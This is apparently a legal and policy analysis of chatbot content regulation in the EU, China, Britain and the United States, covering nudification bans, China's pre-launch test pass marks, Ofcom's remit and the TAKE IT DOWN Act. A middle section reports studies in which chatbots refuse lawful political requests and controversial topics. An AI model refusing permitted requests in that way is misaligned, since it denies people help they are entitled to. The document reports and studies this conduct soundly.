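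The ban and the DSA strengthen each other. Under the DSA, illegal content includes information about products and services that break EU law. Since the ban took effect, a listing for a nudification app advertises an illegal product, so a store that learns of the listing and leaves it up risks losing its exemption from liability. Before the ban, people who reported these apps often had to rely on the store's own policies. For a developer in Hong Kong who ignores European fines, removal from the stores may be the only effective penalty.

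### Identity, consent and the power to enforce

In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), Belén Luna Sanz, an advocate for women's and digital rights, objects that requiring the person to be identifiable creates a much higher threshold for protecting victims. The condition is broader than it sounds, because it follows EU data protection law, under which a name, location or online identifier can identify someone, just as a face can. It also matters less in a case against a provider, because if an app undresses anyone in any photograph, the authority doesn't need to identify a particular victim. The objection is stronger in cases against individual deployers, where someone has to connect a picture to a person.

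Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, points out that intimacy differs between cultures. A Muslim woman may experience an AI picture of herself without her hijab as a serious violation, but the ban does not cover it. Pictures of Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni in lingerie, which returned the issue to the headlines shortly before the Parliament's vote, would probably also fall outside it. Legislators chose a list of body parts that companies can build into a classifier and courts can apply. A broader definition would protect more women, but providers would have to guess what each person considers intimate. The DSA's risk duties remain the better tool for such pictures on the largest platforms.

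Semenzin also argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that the victim need not prove its absence. The regulation partly does this by requiring systems intended for intimate material to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that the user ticks on that person's behalf would hardly qualify. A live face check might, but the company would then hold a face scan, which is also sensitive data, alongside the sexual images. General-purpose services can avoid this problem by refusing to make such images. National law still determines who must prove what when a victim sues the person who made the image.

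Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated the package for her political group, expects the cost to be minimal because most providers already have protections. She is probably right about the large companies, but her reasoning has little bearing on companies that don't want to comply.

Enforcement was the weakest point in June. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that her office could not enforce the AI Act until Luxembourg had passed its own law. Only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and Berdaï named Italy and Denmark as among the few that had given theirs the necessary powers. Germany followed in the summer, when its Federal Network Agency took on the role and, according to Köver, received more than 40 new posts for its AI work.

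The AI Office can fill some of the gap for the systems it alone supervises, such as ChatGPT and Grok. If a national authority asks it to act on one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Commission says people can also enforce the bans directly in court.

Neither route does much about small nudification apps built on somebody else's model, which are left to national authorities. The ban applies to foreign developers who serve Europeans, as Euronews notes, and authorities can order unsafe products off the EU market. But an operator outside the EU that sells through its own website and changes its name every few weeks can ignore such an order as long as search engines, advertising networks and payment companies continue to serve it.

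## China's content rules for generative AI

Since 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has been responsible for what the service produces. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion also has to pass a test with fixed pass marks, and an authority has to check its safeguards. The test covers pornography, discrimination and harm to the "national image". By contrast, the EU ban requires safeguards that reliably prevent fake nudes, but it sets no error rate, and no authority has to check the safeguards before launch.

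### Responsible as the producer

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

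Article 9 of the Measures makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content, so the provider cannot rely on a host's exemption. European lawyers still disagree about whose content a chatbot's answer is. Article 4 forbids services from infringing people's right to reputation, and Article 15 requires providers to offer a public complaint channel, publish a time limit for handling complaints, and reply to them. If a Chinese chatbot invented a fraud conviction for the builder in the earlier example, he could complain even though he had never used the chatbot.

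Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. It therefore calls for a lasting correction as well as the removal of a single answer. In the same year, Hacker and colleagues proposed a notice procedure for chatbots but did not specify which fix a company would have to choose.

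If a provider finds someone using the service for illegal activity, the same article requires it to warn, restrict or suspend that person, keep the records and report to the authorities. This is reasonable for a fraudster, but Chinese law also prohibits content "undermining national unity and social stability", so a critic's conversation with a chatbot can become evidence against him.

Most penalties come from existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, as a last step, suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

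### Filing before launch

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. The Chinese term for the filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, which sounds milder than a licence, but Pan and Xu describe it as government approval in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Unfiled models were among the first targets of an enforcement campaign in 2025.

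A company with its own model files it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An app that only calls a model someone else has filed registers with the CAC's local office, and must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of the end of October, up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

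The division of work between the two routes addresses CDT Europe's complaint about untested rented models. If the photo-editing app with two million users operated in China, its maker would have to use a filed model, which its provider would already have tested for nine kinds of discrimination.

### Thirty-one risks

For the filing, a company assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out the method in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654, is a national standard based on that document. It has applied since 1 November 2025 and keeps the same pass marks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration,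 so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight are violations of "core socialist values": subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that the law prohibits.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
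- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and the unauthorised use of someone's likeness.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical information, where answers can be grossly inaccurate or simply useless.

The company then has to reach these marks:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
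|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" material |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
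| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company must update its question banks at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly.

### One test, worked through

Suppose a company wants to file a text chatbot. It writes 2,000 risky questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to distribute the other 870. It draws 1,000 questions at random, and its graders find that 64 of the answers contain one of the listed risks, so the chatbot scores 93.6% and passes this part.

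The next test uses 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse. It refuses 279, or 93%, and fails, because it needs to refuse at least 285. The company trains it to be more cautious, and it then refuses 291. But it now also refuses 24 of the 300 harmless questions that it should answer, and the limit is 15. After more adjustment, it refuses 287 of the first set and 13 of the second, and passes both tests. The limit on refusing harmless questions prevents the company from passing the first test by making the chatbot refuse everything.

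The 90% pass mark is less strict than it looks because it pools all the risks. The sample would include only about ten of the 20 questions on defamation, so a chatbot that defamed somebody in every answer to them would lose only about one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this. The company also writes the questions and grades the answers, although TC260-003 required three senior people to sign the report. According to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote, CAC teams run their own audits, which focus on politically sensitive questions.

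### What acts on the model and what acts on the service

The rules on training data and the three tests of answers apply to the model itself. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any processing, so a company cannot reach it by filtering the model's answers. That is stricter than the EU ban, under which an output filter may be enough.

The other requirements apply to the service. The provider must screen what users type, employ enough people to monitor the service, accept complaints and, if minors may use it, let guardians limit their time. Under TC260-003, providers were to act against a user, for example by suspending the service, after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose and announce its own number. It also requires models that run on a phone to check their output against a keyword list and keep safety logs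 that can be uploaded when the phone is online or exported from the phone itself. These rules partly address the problem of people running models at home, but only when they use an official product.

TC260-003 also told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the instruction. The Chinese standard requires thousands of test questions on content but none on weapons. The EU's code for general-purpose AI, by contrast, makes frontier developers test for weapons risks and lets them decide whether illegal content is a systemic risk.

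### Labels, incidents and new kinds of service

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. This duty resembles the EU's marking rule. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's rules, reports that more than 30 companies in Shanghai have been testing whether they can read each other's hidden marks. In February 2026, the CAC cracked down on false information spread without AI labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

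A TC260 guide from September 2025 applies the same reporting rule to answers that seriously breach core socialist values and to large data leaks. Providers should report either kind of incident immediately if it happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a bad effect on society. The EU code allows between two and 15 days for reporting.

The main change in 2026 concerned companion chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by the law firm Han Kun, describes new measures on services that imitate human interaction as the latest step in a now largely complete system. The CAC's November notice includes one newly filed service of this kind and three that run on phones. The measures give China specific rules for companion apps, which can escape the DSA's strictest tier.

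### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

When asked sensitive questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes it unlikely that Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious in general.

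The evidence of distortion is more mixed. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were within the 6% to 10% range of the American models in the comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Models sometimes invent facts about people they know little about, so a single error doesn't prove censorship. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

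Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten newer ones with a better design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Asked in English for help with a petition, Kimi wrote a detailed plan for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

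The chatbots refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% and 24% respectively. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also focused on organising, tolerating a good deal of criticism but removing posts that could bring people together. The chatbots were less tolerant, refusing 42% of requests to express criticism that involved no organising, although three of the four models correctly classified 95% of such requests as non-mobilising when the researchers asked them to.

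When the Chinese models refused questions in English, they usually did so explicitly. In Chinese, they gave a heavily qualified answer or sent the user to official channels in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would miss most of these responses.

Neither study proves that the regulations caused the refusals. When Liu and colleagues compared how often Chinese and American models refused political and other harmful requests, the difference could have been due to chance. Training data is another possible cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, describes a *Nature* study in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. The retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. But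 training data alone does not easily explain why a model helps with a petition in Canada and not in China. Pan and Xu also cite direct evidence from the regulator. In a report on its 2025 campaign, the CAC said that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### Refusals outside China

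Chatbots also refuse too much when no law requires it. In early 2024 a study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, found that most chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts on controversial subjects, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. They often argued one side of a question but not the other. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) notes that some models had become more open by April 2025. Companies can relax limits they set themselves when users complain, but a company in China cannot relax the 95% refusal threshold.

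American models may also have picked up some restrictions from abroad. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes asking ten models from six companies for material criticising political leaders, using an address in Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism, among them China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump, Osmonbekov reports, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. The Board did not establish the cause. In its full report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), it warns that applications built on these models could spread the restrictions unintentionally.

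*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found a similar pattern in answers to questions about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models refused very often when asked in Russian. Some of those refusals happened only because the model did not know the person.

The free-expression objection applies to any duty on providers, including one imposed by a democracy. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why such duties restrict expression more than duties on platforms. First, a platform removes particular posts, while a chatbot's restriction applies to every request on the subject, however the user words it. Second, outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal. Third, chatbots help people draft, translate and organise, which platform moderation never touched.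 Although a removed post can be published elsewhere, a person who is refused help with a petition may never write it.

China's 5% limit on wrongful refusals counters the incentive to over-block, and neither the DSA nor the AI Act sets a comparable number. The limit evidently does not protect criticism of the government, because each company writes its own bank of questions that the chatbot should answer. The bank must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", but a company can fill it with questions that have an approved answer.

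### What a democracy could borrow

The Chinese authorities say they give equal weight to development and security. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million in* (2026) describes a report by the China Internet Network Information Centre that calls the approach "inclusive yet cautious" and puts the number of generative AI users at more than 700 million in June 2026. The growth in users supports the claim that the rules leave room for industry, as do the exemption for research and the simpler route for apps. Most of the 31 listed risks would also be uncontroversial elsewhere, since 23 are outside the group on socialist values, and that group includes terrorism and ethnic hatred. Checking a chatbot before hundreds of millions of people use it is also sensible, because its answers are not posts that a moderator can remove afterwards.

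The rationale is much weaker for the political items. "Harming the national image" has no definition that a company could apply consistently, and the chatbots refuse questions from the people best placed to contest it. The Future of Free Speech concludes that China's rules turn AI governance into a digital extension of authoritarian speech control. That conclusion is fair for the first group of risks but too sweeping for the defamation and privacy rules.

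Several parts of China's rules do not depend on its politics. A democracy could require apps to name the model they use and to open their complaint channels to people who never used the service. It could test a model's unfiltered output, and set both a minimum rate for refusing forbidden requests and a maximum rate for refusing legitimate ones. The maximum would be useful for the EU's ban on fake nudes, where nobody yet knows how many swimwear adverts a filter may block. China's pass marks would be too low for such images. In the earlier image service example, a 95% block rate in daily use would let through 50 fake nudes a day instead of 20.

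A democracy should not copy the duty to report users or the open-ended list of prohibited subjects. Abuse would be harder if an independent body wrote the test questions and most of them were published, and courts would need to be able to review the list. Even then, there is a risk that later versions of the test could be misused. The company has to update its questions every month, and the same process works for questions on any subject. A later government could add 50 questions about its own critics without going back to parliament, and the public would see only that the chatbot had become less helpful.

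## British online safety law and chatbots

In Britain, a company may have no content duties for its chatbot, depending on whether users can share what the chatbot writes, whether it searches the web and whether it can make pornography. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social networks and search engines. The services the Act covers must protect all users from illegal content, and under-18s from harmful material as well, according to Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The Act became law in October 2023 and should be fully in operation by mid-2027.

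Providers have to assess the risks on their services and take proportionate measures against them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends measures in codes of practice. Britain has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so nobody has a general duty to assess a model before releasing it.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) followed several distressing cases. On one platform, users had made "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British girls who had died. The letter and a later guide, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), describe the features that bring a chatbot under the Online Safety Act.

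| What the chatbot does | Type of service | What the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lets users share its output or talk to it in a group chat | User-to-user | Content that users share |
| Lets users publish characters they have made | User-to-user | Everything those characters produce |
| Searches more than one website or database | Search | What users find in or through search results |
| Generates pornographic images, video or audio | Pornography | Age checks |
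| None of these | Unregulated | Nothing |

The pornography rules cover images, video and audio, so a chatbot that offers sexual role-play only in text needs no age check under them.

The search category is harder to apply. According to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*, the statutory test is whether users can search more than one website or database. Ofcom gives the example of a chatbot that fetches live results from health websites, which meets the test. But a member of the House of Lords complained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* that some companies say generative AI is a search service and others say it is not. According to MLex, Ofcom admitted in November 2025 that chatbots such as ChatGPT fall in a grey area, and its official Mark Bunting described its approach as "case by case".

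Even a chatbot that counts as a search service is only partly covered. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the duties on illegal content and child safety do not apply to a reply that involves neither a web search nor sharing between users. They would not cover ChatGPT's reply to the teenager who wants to hurt himself if it answered without searching. Whether EU law would cover such a reply is still unsettled.

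The British government's July response to its consultation on children's lives online, *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), says that the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most, and that those services must act on content such as instructions for eating disorders. Ofcom, however, reads the Act as covering the services but not every answer they give.

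### Two apps that differ by one button

Suppose two companies license the same language model and sell almost identical companion apps, except that one lets users post conversations to a gallery for other users to read. Neither app searches the web or makes pornography. A 15-year-old girl tells a character that she wants to lose weight, and the character explains how to hide skipped meals from her parents.

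If her app has no button, the company has no duties to her under the Act. It does not have to find out whether children use the app, offer a way to report the reply, or change the character afterwards.

The company with the button runs a user-to-user service. It must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the app, the risk of content harmful to them. It must also reduce those risks, make reporting easy and deal with complaints. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), fines for breaking these duties can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

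It is less certain that the sharing button protects this girl. Ofcom's February statement words the rule in two ways. The main text covers images and videos that "can be shared with other users", which, read generously, would include every reply in an app with a sharing button. A footnote covers content "shared by users with each other", which would include her conversation only if she posted it. The footnote seems closer to the law, because Ofcom's 2024 letter defines user-generated content as something other users can encounter, and nobody else can encounter a reply that stays in her private history. She may still benefit indirectly, since a company that improves its filters for the gallery will probably use them in private chats too.

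The company could also escape most of these duties by deleting the button. That would make the girl no safer.

The result changes again if another user wrote the character and published it in the app's library. Ofcom treats everything such a character produces as user-generated content, so the advice on skipping meals is covered even if she never shares it. The company therefore has more duties for a character written by a user than for one written by its own staff. This distinction made some sense in a law meant to make hosts responsible for what their users publish to one another, but it is a poor way to decide which chatbots need safeguards.

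### Ofcom's investigations

The Act plainly applied to the sexualised pictures that Grok's account posted on X, because X is a social network. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later, two weeks before the European Commission opened its own. Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risks, took proportionate steps to prevent users from seeing illegal intimate images and child abuse material, and removed such material quickly.

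Ofcom's investigation of X was still open when Ofcom last updated its page on 14 October, and Ofcom had made no findings. Investigators had discovered that unverified accounts could see some pornography behind X's age checks under certain conditions, a problem that had little to do with Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom expected to publish another update before the end of the year.

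Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, though it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography. Since 6 February 2026, British law has made it an offence to create a fake nude like the one the man made of his former colleague, or to ask for one. In Britain he would commit a crime by typing his request into an app like Grok's, but the Online Safety Act would not require the app to refuse it.

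The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. At least where personal data is involved, data protection law therefore lets a British regulator examine a model's development, which the Online Safety Act does not cover.

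Ofcom has also investigated a companion chatbot, but only over age checks. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reports that the provider, Novi Ltd, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain. Ofcom appears to have published no outcome. The pornography rules allowed it to investigate the age checks, but would not let it examine what the characters say to lonely or suicidal users.

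### What Parliament changed in 2026

On 16 February 2026, during Ofcom's Grok investigation, the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The House of Lords went further on 18 March, voting to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes. The government preferred regulation to prosecution, and the House of Commons rejected the offence on 14 April, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026).

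The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers a power to make rules later. Section 248 inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. This lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks of harm from "illegal AI-generated content" and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, "no matter what proportion" of its content is AI-generated. Both companion apps and the photo-editing app with two million users would qualify.

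Ministers may then:

- extend to AI services the duties of risk assessment, prevention, reporting and complaints that already bind social networks;
- cover the *design* of a service as well as its output, so far as it relates to illegal content;
- require providers to report AI-generated child abuse material, as social networks must;
- give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information and impose fines;
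- exempt particular kinds of service, or bring in services based abroad.

The power took effect as soon as the Act passed, but it creates no duty until ministers use it, so chatbots the law does not already cover remain outside it for now. By 31 December 2026, ministers must either lay draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) described new duties as unlikely before 2027. In late November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described them as duties the government "plans to introduce".

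If ministers use the power in full, British chatbot users could get something like the notice procedure that Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed in 2023. It would not help a builder whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster, because the Online Safety Act defines illegal content as content that amounts to a criminal offence, and defamation is normally a civil matter.

The new section still regulates services. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is not using an internet service, and a developer that only publishes a model for download does not seem to provide an AI service. The 2026 Act deals with models through narrow criminal offences. One covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes this as a ban on models "optimised" for that purpose. Another covers making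 or supplying nudification tools. Because the first offence includes possession, it can apply to someone who runs such a model at home, which the EU's ban on AI systems would probably not cover. Neither offence requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it.

A second set of rules will protect children from chatbots even when the content is legal. In its June progress statement, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), DSIT promised to keep under-18s off chatbots whose main purpose is to offer sexual relationships. Children will still be able to use general-purpose chatbots, but anyone who wants sexually explicit features will have to prove they are an adult. In July the department added compulsory breaks for under-18s to its plans. It also said it would act on harmful mental health advice, if necessary by banning children from particular services. These measures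 will need regulations under a separate law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026.

### How far should the law reach into a private chat?

Child-safety campaigners had complained about the gap long before Grok. In April 2025, Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, called Ofcom's response "muddled and confused" because the regulator had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal-content duties (The Star, *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*, 2025). Ofcom has since given a much clearer answer, which confirmed the gap. Ofcom's survey of August and September 2026 found that 81% of British children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 9% had turned to one for company or someone to talk to.

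Baroness Kidron, founder of the children's rights group 5Rights, thinks the new power is too weak. In the Lords debate of 18 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she objected that it did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content. She also said that a child whom a chatbot entraps has "nowhere to turn", since Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police have no perpetrator to pursue. The missing definition is the least important of these objections, because "AI service" is wide enough to include any online chatbot. Her point about illegal content is stronger, because advice on hiding skipped meals may not break any criminal law, and many offences depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to text written by software. Ministers can amend the Act's provisions on bots to deal with intent, but the section 216A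 power does not extend to lawful advice that harms a child.

The free-expression argument against applying these duties to chatbots is that a conversation with a chatbot has no audience. If a man drafts an angry pamphlet with a chatbot and never publishes it, it is hard to say whom the law would protect by stopping him. A duty to prevent illegal output also gives the company a reason to screen what people type in private, including confessions, medical questions and jokes. Refusals can also restrict expression more than deleting posts does, as Liu and colleagues argued about Chinese chatbots.

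These objections have had little influence on the British debate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) observes that free speech and privacy were prominent when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act but have since given way to child protection. The Act requires services to have "particular regard" to free speech and privacy. That duty is one of those ministers may extend to AI services. Section 216A does not require them to include it, but they should. They should also limit any reporting duty to child abuse material, as the power now does, because a wider duty would resemble China's duty to report users.

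The argument from privacy is weaker when the chatbot itself does the harm. The girl in the example did not ask for privacy from the company, which wrote the character and received every message. A rule against the character coaching her to starve restricts what the company sells to children, and it needn't restrict what she can say as long as the company changes the character's replies instead of reporting or suspending her.

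### The case for product-safety law

That reasoning leads some people to treat a chatbot as a product. Social networks can say that their users write the posts, but a companion app's maker chose the model, wrote the character and decided how hard it should try to keep a child talking. According to Biometric Update's *UK online safety debate turns to who enforces age restrictions*, Arabella Skinner of Health Professionals for Safer Screens argues that laws should target harmful design instead of particular platforms. She was talking about social media, but her argument applies at least as well to companions. A child can become dependent on one over several months without reading a single illegal sentence, so there would be nothing to remove under a rule about content.

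Britain already applies product safety rules to a few chatbots. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates chatbots as medical devices if they claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, whether or not they have a sharing button. But its remit depends on what the maker claims, so a companion chatbot that presents itself as a "friend" may fall outside it even if it gives the same advice. The compulsory breaks are also closer to product safety than to moderation, because they apply whatever the conversation is about.

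It is harder to decide when a general-purpose chatbot is defective than when a kettle is, because a chatbot that discusses calories may help one teenager and harm another. The Lords' criminal offence would have left companies to guess what counted as defective and face prosecution if they guessed wrong, whereas a regulator can set tests and revise them. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would further complicate an Act he already finds too prescriptive. A separate product law might be simpler, though it would take longer to pass.

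It is also unclear whether the existing model works well enough to copy. At a hearing of the Lords inquiry into the Act on 3 November 2026, the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited a report in which Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, and exposure might have risen without the duties. Still, the finding is a reason for ministers to require evidence that a chatbot's safeguards work, such as tests with simulated teenagers over long conversations, instead of only extending to chatbots the paperwork that social networks already complete.

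## American takedown and frontier-model laws

American legislators have so far put content duties and model duties in separate laws. A federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images at the request of the person shown, and a few states require developers of the largest AI models to plan for catastrophes and report on them. Neither kind of law covers most of what chatbots tell people in private, and users, their families and state attorneys general have sued over those conversations.

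### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a removal procedure and made it a federal crime to knowingly publish online an intimate image of an identifiable person. The image can be real or a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to harm that person or did so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

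The man who had a chatbot fake an image of his former colleague would commit this crime only when he posted it under her name. In Britain, asking the chatbot for the image is itself an offence.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the law's criminal ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect at once, while platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, a person shown in such an image has been able to send the platform a signed request with enough information to find the image, a short statement of their good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and their contact details. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving the request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

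Unlike the DSA's notice procedure, the Act sets a deadline in hours, but it gives the person who posted the material no statement of reasons or right to complain. A platform that refuses a valid request risks a penalty, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith because it looked unlawful is protected. The exception for matters of public concern applies only to the crime, so a politician could use the removal procedure against a genuine and newsworthy photograph. Most requests will not raise this problem, but platforms have a stronger incentive to remove too much than they do in Europe.

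The removal procedure applies to services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, which includes X but normally not chatbots. It also applies to services that regularly publish or "make available" non-consensual intimate images, which might include a nudification site. Even when a service is covered, victims can request removal only of images they know exist.

Removal cannot keep up with an image generator either. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would post nearly 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours X has to act on one removal request. Many of Grok's images would also fall outside the Act, which covers nudity and sexual conduct but not pictures of people in bikinis.

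The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the duty began, and opened a complaints website on the day it took effect (FTC, 2026). A day later it sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains what victims can do when a platform misses the deadline. The agency appears to have announced no penalties so far.

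Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). If courts treat each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could face up to about $53 million in penalties. Mondaq adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked platforms to go further than the statute and consider using hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a removed image when somebody uploads it again. Victims would then not have to report the same picture repeatedly.

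### What counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

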